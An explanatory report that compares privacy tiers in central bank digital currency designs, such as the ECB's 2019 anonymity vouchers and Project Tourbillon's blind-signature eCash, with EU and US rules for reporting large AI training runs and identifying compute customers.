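# Privacy tiers in central bank digital currencies as models for reporting AI training runs

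## What payment systems and compute-reporting rules reveal about their users

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that is a direct claim on a central bank, like a banknote, rather than on a commercial bank, like the balance in a current account. Central banks also use the term for money that only financial institutions can hold, but here it means the kind the public would use. CBDC designers must decide how much the system will record about the people who pay with it, and several designs keep some payments private while tying others to a verified identity. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same question. They want to know who is training the largest AI models, but much of that training runs on rented chips, and the companies that rent them out also serve hospitals and game studios whose computing regulators have no reason to monitor.

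In both fields, an authority wants to know about a few large or risky transactions without recording everyone's, but someone has to check many transactions to find those few. A bank cannot tell that a deposit is the third of the day from the same person without knowing something about that person. A cloud company cannot identify customers with Chinese parent companies, as US rules now pressure it to do, without also asking its other customers about their ownership. A system's design can still change who does the checking, how much information they keep and what they pass on.

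### Private and identified payments

In most countries, money reaches the public through a two-tier banking system. The central bank, the first tier, issues banknotes and keeps accounts for commercial banks. The commercial banks, the second tier, keep accounts for everyone else. Under most CBDC plans, the central bank would likewise issue the money, while banks and payment companies would open the wallets and deal with customers. Information about customers can therefore stay at the second tier. A bank may know a customer's name while the central bank sees only a pseudonym, a stable identifier that links one party's records without stating a name. Calling a payment "private" is thus unclear without specifying from whom, because the shop, the shop's bank, the payer's bank, the central bank and the police may each see different information.

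The law requires the second tier to carry out two kinds of checks. An identity check, known as "know your customer" (KYC), verifies who a customer is, usually against a passport or similar document when the account is opened. Anti-money-laundering (AML) checks screen payments and customers for signs of laundering or terrorist financing, and continue while the account is open.

Much of anti-money-laundering law works by thresholds. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, calls for an identity check on one-off customers whose transactions exceed 15,000 dollars or euros. US banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. People can evade such rules by structuring, which means dividing a large transaction into parts that each stay below the threshold. US law makes structuring a crime even if the money was obtained legally.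 It also requires banks to add up the cash transactions they know to be one person's over the day, which they can do only if they recognise the customer each time. A threshold that resists structuring, whether for cash or computing, therefore needs some kind of identifier below the threshold as well as above it.

Payment privacy comes in roughly three levels:

- *Confidential.* An intermediary knows who paid whom and keeps it from outsiders. A debit card payment at a supermarket works this way: the bank sees the name, the shop and the sum, and the police can get them by legal process.
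- *Pseudonymous.* The record shows an identifier but no name. In a bitcoin payment, anyone can read on the public ledger that one address paid another. All the payments from an address hang together, though, so whoever connects it to a person once (through an exchange that ran an identity check, say) can read the whole history.
- *Anonymous.* No record connects the payment to the payer. A coffee that someone buys with a banknote is the usual example.

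Even a banknote protects its owner's privacy only to the extent that other people could have made the same payment. The group of parties who could have made a given record is called the anonymity set. Someone who was the café's only customer that morning has an anonymity set of one, however they paid.

A privacy tier is a class of transactions or users for which a system reveals a set amount of identifying information to specified parties. Designers have separated tiers in four ways. The first is by amount, so that payments within some allowance stay private. The second is by channel, so that a payment made directly between two devices leaves less of a trace than one made through a bank's servers. The third is by party, so that the system hides one side of a payment and shows the other. The fourth is by level of identity check, so that a user who proves little gets a wallet with low limits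 and a user who shows a passport gets one with higher limits.

Central bank digital currency designs differ in what determines a user's privacy. In the European Central Bank's 2019 prototype, which used anonymity vouchers, privacy depended on the amount of the payment. In the planned digital euro, it depends on the payment channel. In Project Tourbillon, a Bank for International Settlements experiment in payer anonymity, it depended on whether the user was paying or being paid. In the tiered wallets already used in countries such as China and Nigeria, it depends on the level of identity check.

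In most of these designs, the size of a payment does not by itself determine whether the payer is identified. Tourbillon has no amount tier, so it hides the payer whatever the size of the payment. An online digital euro payment would go through a bank even if it were only for a newspaper. In a tiered wallet, users who want to make large payments must first identify themselves, and from then on their small purchases also come from an identified wallet. Many designs also include a holding limit, which caps how much digital currency one person may hold. This limits how much anyone can move privately, but reaching the cap does not by itself reveal the holder's name.

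### How large a reportable training run is

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially extends an AI model. Its size is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A compute provider is a company that rents out the chips on which customers train or run AI models. Two reporting thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, recur in the law.

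Those numbers mean little without a chip to divide them by. Nvidia's H100, the workhorse of AI training from about 2023, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which gives:

- 10^25 FLOP ≈ 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 29 days
- 10^26 FLOP ≈ 2.9 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days

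At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the smaller run costs about $14 million and the larger about $140 million. Newer chips do more than twice the work per day, so reaching a fixed FLOP threshold takes fewer chip-days with each generation.

Large training runs are easier to notice than large payments in one respect, because no compute provider overlooks a customer who spends $14 million, but they are harder to notice in others. A payment record states the amount, whereas a training run's total compute accumulates over weeks, and the provider meters chip-hours, from which it can estimate an upper bound on the FLOP. The provider may not know whether the customer is training a model or serving a finished one to the public, since both use the same chips. A customer can also divide a run among several providers, none of which sees the total.

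The anonymity set is also tiny. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted just over thirty published models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from a smaller number of companies. Readers could often guess which company had filed a report that left out its name but gave the date, region and size of the training run.

### The European rule

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class of models with systemic risk, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the condition or once it becomes known that it will. Companies book their chips well ahead, so the duty can arise before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model,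 exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class, somewhat as a bank must report a small payment that looks suspicious, and it must publish a list of the models in the class.

The Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", which is different from a compute provider. Under these two articles, the developer reports itself, and the company that rented out the chips has no duty to tell the Commission about its customers. This protects the customers' privacy from the state, but the system then relies on developers to count their compute correctly and report themselves. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty applies to anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

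That amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in late July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main effects as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide to the Act, lists eleven changes and says none of them rolled back anything already in force. If that is right, the 10^25 presumption and the notification duty, which have applied since August 2025, are unchanged.

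### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to requiring compute providers to report their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a two-layer rule for US cloud companies and their foreign resellers.

The first was an identity check, in which providers would have collected and verified a foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) the customer used to reach the account. Providers would have had to ask all their customers to find out which ones were foreign.

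Under the second layer, a provider that knew of a foreign customer's training run on a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it to the department. The report would have included the identifying details above and facts about the run, such as its estimated number of operations and its start and end dates. In payments terms, the provider would have kept every foreign customer's identity confidential, except from the government in the few cases it had to report.

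The identity check rested on an executive order from January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule. This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty, and no final version of the rule seems to have followed. He did not revoke the 2021 order that day, so a later administration could still use it to require identity checks, subject to the constitutional objections that compute reporting attracts.

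A companion proposal of September 2024 would have required US developers to report quarterly on their own runs above 10^26 FLOP, but it also stalled. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses the same threshold to determine which developers must publish safety information, but it does not require compute providers to report anyone.

### What US export rules ask about end users

Identity checks on computing have since returned to US policy through export controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. A company that could not lawfully buy an advanced US chip could still rent time on one in a third country.

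The first step towards closing the gap concerned licences to export chips to China. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January requires applicants to list remote end users that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The recipient of the chips must run "rigorous" identity checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. This is among the most direct forms of disclosure, because the government receives the users' names. The requirement is based on nationality and applies to users of any size.

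A broader rule followed in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This requirement applies to data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories.

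The identification duty depends on a licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator gains little by not asking who its customers are.

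"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the 40% utilisation assumed above, 760 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The threshold measures how much capacity a group of customers can draw on, not whether anyone is training a model, so an operator could cross it by serving chatbots.

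The drafters plainly had structuring in mind. Computing power is counted across "linked data centers", facilities networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several connected buildings. The requirement also applies if the operator changes its customers after the chips arrive, which makes it closer to continuing AML monitoring than to a one-time identity check. It is less clear from the law firms' summaries whether customers are counted together or separately. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies" of the listed kind, which suggests adding them all together, while Wiley writes of "an entity". If the count were per entity, a group of nominally separate customers could each stay below the threshold, and the ownership checks would have to catch them.

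The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Public comments are open until 19 January, so the details may still change. As it stands, the US government would learn a customer's name mainly through licence applications and investigations, and the data centre would learn far more than the government. A developer headquartered in the US or Europe can still train a model of any size on rented chips without the rule requiring anyone to report the run.

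### Early proposals for checks by compute providers

The idea of applying banks' identity checks to AI computing predates all of these export rules. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require compute providers to verify customers who buy computing power above a threshold, keep records on them and report those who pose a high risk. The threshold would change as chips and training methods improved, and would be high enough not to affect ordinary developers.

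Egan and Heim had practical reasons for not relying on chip export controls alone. A seller loses control of a chip once it is sold, but a provider that rents out access can measure how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time. Their scheme would also have shown when a restricted company was renting chips it could not buy, a gap that BIS partly closed three years later. It would not have covered companies that own their data centres, since they have no outside provider to check them. It also needed other countries to join, or customers could move their business abroad.

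*Governing Through the Cloud*, published by Heim and seven co-authors in March 2024, took the idea further by giving compute providers four roles: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by withdrawing service. Record-keeping requires the least change. Providers already know from billing who pays, how many chips of which type each customer uses, and for how long, and they can use this to estimate the size of a run without opening the customer's code or data. Verification is harder because providers have to infer whether a customer is training a model from signs such as the pattern of traffic between chips, which the customer could try to disguise.

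In both proposals, the provider knows the customer's name from the start, and the threshold determines only what the provider must keep and report. This is the confidential level of privacy, which debit cards also offer, and it depends on trusting the provider with the customer's records.

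## The ECB's 2019 anonymity vouchers

On 17 December 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies*, a short paper about a prototype payment system. Users could spend a limited amount in each period without an anti-money-laundering authority learning about the payments. The authority checked every payment beyond that allowance. EUROchain, a research network of Europe's central banks, built the prototype with the consultancy Accenture and the software company R3, according to The Global Treasurer's *ECB explores anonymity in CBDC transactions* (2020).

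The ECB presented the system as a proof of concept that worked "in a simplified environment", a caveat repeated in Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB paper on exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies* (2019). It also saw "no immediate need" for concrete steps towards issuing such a currency, as quoted in Finextra's *ECB tackles anonymity and AML compliance in digital currency issuance*. The prototype is good evidence that engineers can build the mechanism, but neither ordinary people nor criminals ever used it, so it doesn't show how people would spend their allowance or how hard it would be for criminals to get round the system.

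### The parties and the ledger

The network had four members, each with its own computer: a central bank, an AML authority and two intermediaries, which stood in for the banks and payment companies of a real system. Users were not members. As under most CBDC plans, they dealt with an intermediary and not with the central bank. The Block's *ECB builds proof-of-concept for anonymous transactions using central bank-backed digital currency* explains that the intermediary processed its users' payments and kept the records. The intermediary knew its users' names, but the rest of the network knew each user only by a pseudonym.

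In ordinary banking, each bank runs its own anti-money-laundering (AML) checks. The prototype gave these checks to a single AML authority, which rejected payments to banned users. The authority also issued the anonymity vouchers, according to the trade publication Ledger Insights. Each voucher was a digital token that let a user pay one unit of currency anonymously, so an anonymous payment of 30 units required 30 vouchers.

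All four members ran Corda, R3's distributed ledger software. A distributed ledger is a record that several organisations maintain together, so that none has to trust another with the master copy. Corda sends a transaction only to the members that need it, whereas Bitcoin's ledger is public. A payment between customers of the two intermediaries therefore did not automatically reach the AML authority, and the designers could choose which payments it would see.

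### Two routes for a payment

Suppose one unit is worth one euro and Alice receives 100 vouchers at the start of the month. She wants to pay 30 euros to Bob, who uses the other intermediary.

1. Alice tells her intermediary to send 30 units to Bob's pseudonym. The intermediary knows her name, her balance and the amount, but it does not know who Bob is.
2. The intermediary's software checks that Alice has at least 30 vouchers and attaches 30 of them to the payment. Since they cover the full amount, the software does not contact the AML authority, which learns nothing about the payment.
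3. Bob's intermediary receives the units and checks that they are genuine by following their earlier transfers back to the central bank. It sees the amount and a chain of pseudonyms, including Alice's.
4. Bob's intermediary credits Bob. It knows his name and that he received 30 euros, but not who sent them.

Alice now has 70 vouchers. She pays another 50 euros in the same way, which leaves her with 20. When she then tries to pay 40 euros, she has too few vouchers, so her intermediary's software sends the payment to the AML authority instead. The authority learns who is paying, who is receiving and how much, and checks these details against its rules and its list of banned users. The payment goes on to Bob's intermediary only if the authority approves it.

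| Party | Payment with vouchers | Payment sent for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's intermediary | Payer's name, amount, payee's pseudonym | The same |
| Payee's intermediary | Payee's name, amount, payer's pseudonym, earlier transfers of the units | The same |
| AML authority | Nothing | Both names and the amount |
| Central bank | No names; the units' past transfers once they return to it | The same |

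The two routes differ only in what the AML authority sees. On both, Alice's own intermediary knows who she is, and pseudonyms hide her identity from Bob's intermediary and the central bank. In the terms of the previous section, her payments are confidential at her own intermediary and pseudonymous elsewhere. The vouchers also hide her payments from the AML authority.

Alice would still have considerable privacy. Her intermediary would see that she had spent 30 euros but, unlike a bank handling a debit card payment, could not tell whether she had spent them at a pharmacy or a bar.

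### A cap on the month's total

The cap applies to the total a user pays anonymously in a period, not to each payment. If Alice spent all 100 vouchers on one purchase on the first of the month, her payment for a two-euro coffee on the 28th would go to the AML authority. No payment larger than the allowance can be anonymous, and many small payments will not be either. The ECB and most news reports were therefore only roughly right to describe the system as giving privacy to low-value payments and checking high-value ones.

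A cap on the total makes structuring much less useful. If the rule exempted any payment below 50 euros, someone could move 1,000 euros unseen in 25 payments of 40. With vouchers, those 25 payments would need 1,000 vouchers, the same as one large payment. Alice could split her 40-euro payment into one of 20 with vouchers and one of 20 without, but her anonymous total for the month would still be 100. The ECB gave this as the reason for the cap in its 2021 summary of the work, *The Eurosystem's analysis of privacy-enhancing techniques in central bank digital currencies*. (The Eurosystem is the ECB together with the national central banks of the euro area.)

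Vouchers enforce a monthly limit without the usual running total for each person, which would itself be a record of what the person spent. The AML authority gives each person 100 vouchers a month, and each works only once, so nobody can spend more than 100 anonymously. Ration books similarly let a ministry limit a family's sugar without knowing which day they bought it.

The secrecy is incomplete, because anyone who can count Alice's remaining vouchers can work out how many she has spent. If she has 20 of her 100 left, she has spent 80. Her intermediary can work this out because its software attaches the vouchers, but it already knows the amounts of her payments. The AML authority cannot, provided that unused vouchers lapse and nobody returns them to it.

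The vouchers also had to expire. Otherwise Alice could save a year's worth and move 1,200 euros anonymously at once, despite the monthly cap. The length of the period matters as much as the number of vouchers. Ledger Insights gave the example of 150 euros a day, which would come to 4,500 euros in a 30-day month. EU law at the time allowed anonymous electronic money, such as prepaid cards, up to 150 euros a month (Gross, Sedlmeir and colleagues, 2022, *Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-like Privacy*).

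Vouchers were also non-transferable. The authority would issue them to every account holder at regular intervals, whatever their balance, according to CoinDesk's *'Anonymity Vouchers' Could Bring Limited Privacy to CBDCs* (2019). Many people would therefore have vouchers they did not need. If they could sell them, a launderer who bought the allowances of 200 people could move 20,000 euros a month without a check.

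A launderer could still pay those 200 people for the use of their accounts. Gross and colleagues propose a design with similar limits, and they call a black market in accounts its main challenge. Their remedy is to tie each user's digital identity to a secure chip in a phone, so that anyone selling their allowance would also have to hand over the unlocked phone. They consider the remaining risk acceptable. The ECB's vouchers would need similar protection, since a rule against transferring vouchers does not prevent people from lending their accounts.

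The cap also depends on giving each person only one set of vouchers. If Alice could open accounts with both intermediaries under different pseudonyms and collect 100 vouchers for each, her allowance would be 200. Neither intermediary could detect this alone. A single issuer could, but only if it knew which pseudonyms belonged to the same person. An allowance of anonymous computing for AI developers would likewise require the issuer to know which pseudonyms belonged to the same developer.

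### What the prototype left unsolved

The most serious weakness was in the third step of the payment. To check that a unit was genuine, the payee's intermediary had to look at every earlier transfer of that unit, including those that did not involve its own customers.

Pseudonyms offer limited protection against this. Suppose a bakery that uses the same intermediary as Bob pays Alice her wages, and Alice then pays Bob with some of those units. Bob's intermediary traces them back through Alice's pseudonym to the bakery's, which it can match to a name because the bakery is its customer. It now knows that someone the bakery paid has paid Bob. If the bakery has four employees, Alice's anonymity set is very small.

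The problem gets worse as the money gets older. R3, which makes Corda, points out in *Solving CBDC's privacy problem* that a ten-dollar note lasts about five years, while a digital unit could circulate indefinitely, its history growing with each transfer. Someone who collected enough of these histories could find patterns in a single user's behaviour.

The ECB proposed to deal with this by "chain snipping". The central bank would regularly take back the units in circulation and issue new ones with no history, so intermediaries would see only the transfers since the last exchange. The ECB acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Modern Consensus' *Rationing Privacy*, that the central bank "still receives all information carried by redeemed units". The histories would therefore move from many intermediaries to one institution. The intermediaries would still hold the names, which the central bank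 would not have, but a court order or a change in the law could allow the names to be matched to the histories.

The ECB listed other remaining work. Users could not reach their money if their intermediary's systems were down. According to The Block, possible remedies were to let users keep their cryptographic keys on their own phones or to let other intermediaries process their payments. The prototype also needed a connection to the real-time gross settlement system, through which banks settle large sums with one another. Nobody had established whether the prototype could handle a whole country's payments. The ECB also wanted to add more privacy-enhancing techniques.

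Ledger Insights noticed that every payment went through an intermediary, so two people could not pay each other directly, as they can with banknotes. The ECB had not mentioned this restriction.

### Is this anonymity?

Critics said the vouchers did not make payments anonymous. Leo Jakobson, the editor of Modern Consensus, argued that a voucher only got a payment "waved through the first checkpoint", because the central bank still received the units' histories. Jakobson also suggested that using a voucher would itself attract attention.

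The second complaint depends on how people would use the vouchers. If they attached them only to payments they wanted to hide, a voucher would mark a payment as interesting. If the intermediary's software attached them to every payment until they ran out, most would cover routine purchases, and a voucher would reveal very little. But then a user might have none left that month for a purchase they wanted to keep private. The ECB could not have learned which problem would matter more from a prototype without real users.

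A more basic objection is that users have to identify themselves before they receive a voucher. *Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies (CBDC), Disintermediation and Financial Privacy* (2022), a study of the Bahamas' digital currency, raises this objection to the ECB's design but also explains why the identity check is hard to avoid. Without it, people could hide large transfers by making many small ones under several pseudonyms, which the study considers intolerable in a CBDC. The critics are right that users are not anonymous when they join, but no one can enforce a limit per person without being able to tell people apart.

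A system can check identity at the start without letting anyone watch the payments that follow, but the vouchers look weaker on this point. Gross and colleagues class them among the designs that do not support fully private payments, which hide both parties and the amount from everyone else. Their alternative relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything more. The user's phone keeps the balance and the running total. For each payment, it sends the central bank a proof that the user has a valid digital identity, has enough money and is still within the limits. The central bank checks the proof and updates its ledger without learning the names or the amount.

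They discussed this design with 44 experts in 22 interviews, concluded that it was feasible, and expected a payment to take a few seconds at most. A research prototype and an expert review are not much stronger evidence than the ECB's own test, but they do show that anonymous spending can be capped without an intermediary that sees every amount.

Tomescu, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *UTT*, reached a similar result with a monthly "anonymity budget". Users can pay anonymously up to the budget. Further payments either become public or go through whatever checks the operator has chosen. According to Tomescu's website, alinush, Israel's central bank tried the system in a pilot, and the budget works only if something prevents one person from registering several times.

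J. P. Koning, who writes about the history and economics of money, viewed the vouchers more favourably in an essay for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). Koning accepted that the sceptics might be right that this was not genuine anonymity, but thought it a good sign that a central bank was considering financial privacy at all. Koning also accepted limiting anonymity to small amounts as a compromise. Bitcoin had made ransom demands easier because victims could pay from a distance without revealing who collected the money, and fraudsters were using gift cards for much the same reason. But ordinary cards and online wallets pass large amounts of personal data to shops, payment companies and advertisers, and thieves can steal it. A small anonymous allowance would give people some protection from this without being much use for a large ransom.

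Koning compared the vouchers with existing digital payments, while the critics compared them with cash. The prototype offers more privacy than a debit card but much less than cash.

### What became of the vouchers

The ECB remained interested in privacy after it lost interest in vouchers, and in February 2020 it published a study of other privacy techniques with the Bank of Japan. The ECB sorts these techniques into three kinds: keeping records of different users' payments separate, sharing records only in encrypted form, and adding "noise" so that observers cannot easily connect a payment with the people who made it.

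Later that year the ECB published its first full report on a digital euro. According to *The ECB's digital euro* (2020), a post on Koning's blog Moneyness, the ECB said anonymity might have to be "ruled out" because regulations did not allow it in electronic payments. Koning had welcomed the vouchers, and within a year he was reporting a retreat. EU law made the small exception for electronic money mentioned above, but no law had yet set an equivalent limit for a CBDC.

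By April 2021 the ECB was experimenting with ways to keep users' names separate from their payment records. In one design, the operator of the central ledger would record payments between cryptographic keys without knowing whose they were, and only a user's intermediary could match the user's key to a name. The ECB was also testing single-use keys, which would make it harder to build the kind of history that the 2019 prototype exposed. It also experimented with devices that could pay each other offline.

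Fabio Panetta, then the ECB board member in charge of the project, told a committee of the European Parliament in 2022 that full anonymity was "not a viable option". The Digital Pound Foundation's *ECB consults experts over 'privacy-enhancing' digital euro tech* gives two reasons: criminals might use the currency, and the ECB could not limit how much of it people held as an investment. The second reason would apply even without crime, because a holding limit, like the vouchers' cap, depends on telling users apart.

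The ECB continued for a while to consider treating small payments differently, but without the vouchers. An ECB presentation described by CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, set out three options. In the first, intermediaries would see all payments. In the second, they would see all except low-value, low-risk payments. In the third, such payments could take place offline with still more privacy. All three options would require users to identify themselves when they joined, and the ECB took the first as its baseline.

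Nijsse and Pinto (2026) report in *Central Bank Digital Currencies* that the 2025 digital euro design includes neither the vouchers nor the Corda ledger. They compared twenty CBDC projects and found that central banks often explore strong privacy techniques in research and then drop them before launch. They give four reasons: regulators insist on seeing payments, the techniques are slow, it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring if nobody can read the data, and the institutions making the decisions suffer more from weak oversight than from weak privacy.

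Their clearest example is Drex, a Brazilian project. One privacy tool hid payments so well that it could not guarantee regulators the access they required. Another cut the system's capacity from 150 transactions a second to fewer than 10.

The vouchers do not fit the first of these reasons very well. They kept an AML authority in the system, gave it every payment outside the allowance, and let each user's intermediary know the user's name. They may have been too complicated for the privacy they added. When an intermediary has to know its customer anyway, pseudonyms can hide that customer from the central bank without vouchers, and the 2025 design keeps the prototype's pseudonyms. The ECB turned to offline devices for payments with privacy closer to that of cash.

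## Project Tourbillon's tests of anonymous payment

Offline devices are one way to give a digital payment roughly the privacy of cash. Project Tourbillon tried to do it online, and only for the person paying. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, ran the project with the Swiss National Bank and published the results in November 2023. (The US export-control bureau has the same initials, but in this section BIS always means the bank.)

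The project aimed to keep payers anonymous. *Project Tourbillon* (BIS, 2023), the final report, sets out rules under which a consumer who pays a shop does not reveal their identity to the shop, to either side's bank or to the central bank. The shop has less privacy, because the payer knows which shop they are paying and the shop's bank sees the money come in, though the bank keeps that information confidential.

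The payer is anonymous at any amount, so the rules would treat someone buying a car exactly like someone buying a coffee.

Project Tourbillon's team built working software and measured its speed under load. It did not measure anonymity, for example by asking attackers to identify payers from the test data. The claim that payers stay anonymous rests on solid mathematics and on less solid assumptions about what banks would do with the information they hold. BIS describes its own analysis of possible attacks as "rudimentary".

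### The test set-up

The team built two prototypes, eCash 1.0 and eCash 2.0, with help from IBM and the firm Currency Network. Both are based on a 1982 proposal by the cryptographer David Chaum. His company, DigiCash, supplied an early version to commercial banks, including Deutsche Bank, in the 1990s. That version worked, but online shoppers came to prefer credit cards.

Each prototype connected one central bank to four fictional commercial banks on servers in the BIS cloud. Consumers and merchants each had a phone app and used an invented currency, the toubie. To make the load realistic, the team calibrated its test payments on anonymised retail payments from Swiss Interbank Clearing, which settles payments between Swiss banks.

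No members of the public took part, so the project does not show how people would withdraw and spend the money, and anonymity partly depends on that. Chaum and Thomas Moser of the Swiss National Bank, who had co-written both designs, also helped to run the test, Chaum as a technical adviser and Moser as a member of the steering committee. Two outside experts reviewed the work. The designers' involvement probably matters little for a throughput figure, but it matters more for judgements about which attacks are serious.

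### Signing a coin without seeing it

A Tourbillon coin is a digital file with a random serial number, and the central bank turns it into money by signing it. If the central bank could read the number as it signed, it would recognise the coin when a shop handed it in, and the payer's bank could tell the central bank whose it was. Blind signatures prevent this. The central bank signs a disguised version of the number, and the customer then removes the disguise without invalidating the signature.

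*How to Issue a Central Bank Digital Currency* (Chaum, Grothoff and Moser, 2021) gives the formulas for doing this with RSA, a widely used form of cryptography. In an example with small numbers, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public number, *n* = 55. The central bank publishes one exponent, *e* = 3, and keeps another, *d* = 27, secret. Cubing a number and then raising the result to the power 27 gives back the original number.

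1. *Making the coin.* Alice's phone picks a random serial number and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the serial number. Suppose the hash is 9.
2. *Blinding.* The phone picks a random blinding factor, 2, and computes 9 × 2³ = 72. Dividing by 55 leaves 17, and the phone sends only this number for signing.
3. *Signing.* The central bank raises 17 to the power 27, which leaves 8, and sends back the 8.
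4. *Unblinding.* The phone divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4. This is the central bank's signature on 9.
5. *Checking.* Anyone can cube the signature: 4³ = 64, which leaves 9. It matches the hash, so the coin is genuine.

Unblinding works because the central bank's secret exponent turns the 2³ in the blinded number back into 2, which the phone can divide out.

When a shop later hands in the coin, the central bank sees a hash of 9 and a signature of 4. Its records of Alice's withdrawal contain only 17 and 8. Suppose another shop hands in a coin the same day with a hash of 8 and a signature of 2. That coin could also have come from Alice's withdrawal, because a blinding factor of 4 would have produced the same blinded number. The calculation is 8 × 4³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17. Every valid coin of that value fits Alice's record equally well, so even a faster computer could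 not work out which one was hers. Chaum and colleagues conclude that RSA blinding would protect privacy even against a quantum computer.

Protection against forgery, however, depends on keeping the factors of *n* secret. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can easily work out the secret exponent. In a real system *n* has hundreds of digits, and ordinary computers cannot find its factors, but a large quantum computer could. Its owner could then sign coins as the central bank.

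The central bank cannot read a coin's value while signing blind, so it has a separate pair of keys for each denomination. The prototypes had coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 toubies. A coin is worth 8 toubies if the central bank signed it with the key for that denomination.

### Withdrawing and spending in eCash 1.0

Suppose Alice withdraws 15 toubies and spends 10 of them in a bookshop.

1. Her app creates four coins, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, blinds them and sends them to her bank, which checked her identity when she joined.
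2. Her bank blocks 15 toubies in her account and forwards the blinded coins to the central bank.
3. The central bank deducts 15 from the bank's own account, signs the coins and returns them. The bank debits Alice and passes the coins to her app, which unblinds and stores them.
4. At the till, the bookshop's app displays a QR code with the price, the shop's account and a transaction number. Alice scans it, and her app sends the coins worth 2 and 8 straight to the shop's bank.
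5. The shop's bank forwards them to the central bank, which checks the signatures and makes sure that neither coin is on its list of spent coins. It then adds both to the list and credits the shop's bank, which credits the shop.

Alice has a 1 and a 4 left, so she cannot pay exactly 2 or 3. Her app exchanges the 4 for a 2 and two 1s, which lets her pay any whole amount up to 5.

The list of spent coins prevents double-spending. Alice can copy a coin as easily as any other file, but the central bank accepts it only once. The shop cannot pass the coin on and has to redeem it, so each coin is used for only one payment and never builds up the kind of history that exposed users of the ECB's prototype.

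| Party | When Alice withdraws | When Alice pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's bank | Her name, the amount, the coin values and the time | Nothing |
| Bookshop | Nothing | The purchase and the amount |
| Bookshop's bank | Nothing | The shop's name, the amount, the coins and the time |
| Central bank | The name of Alice's bank, the coin values and the blinded coins | The name of the shop's bank and the unblinded coins with their values |

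Alice's bank learns about as much as it would if she withdrew money from a cash machine. With the ECB's vouchers, the bank would also see every payment she made. Chaum and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 and questioned whether the ECB's design offered any more privacy than an ordinary bank account.

The weakness of eCash 1.0 is its vulnerability to counterfeiting. Someone who stole the central bank's secret keys could sign their own coins, which would pass both checks because the signatures would be valid and the coins would not be on the spent list. The central bank could detect the fraud only from its totals or from a suspiciously large redemption. If customers had withdrawn 100 million toubies and spent 70 million, counterfeiters could redeem another 30 million before total redemptions exceeded total withdrawals.

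### The unspent list and the mix network in eCash 2.0

In eCash 2.0 the central bank keeps a list of unspent coins, adding each coin's hash at withdrawal and deleting it when a shop redeems the coin. A counterfeit signed with a stolen key fails immediately because its hash is not on the list. A counterfeiter could not use a listed hash either, because they would need the serial number behind it, which even a quantum computer could not realistically recover from the hash. The list also shrinks as people spend coins, whereas the list of spent coins in eCash 1.0 keeps growing unless old coins expire.

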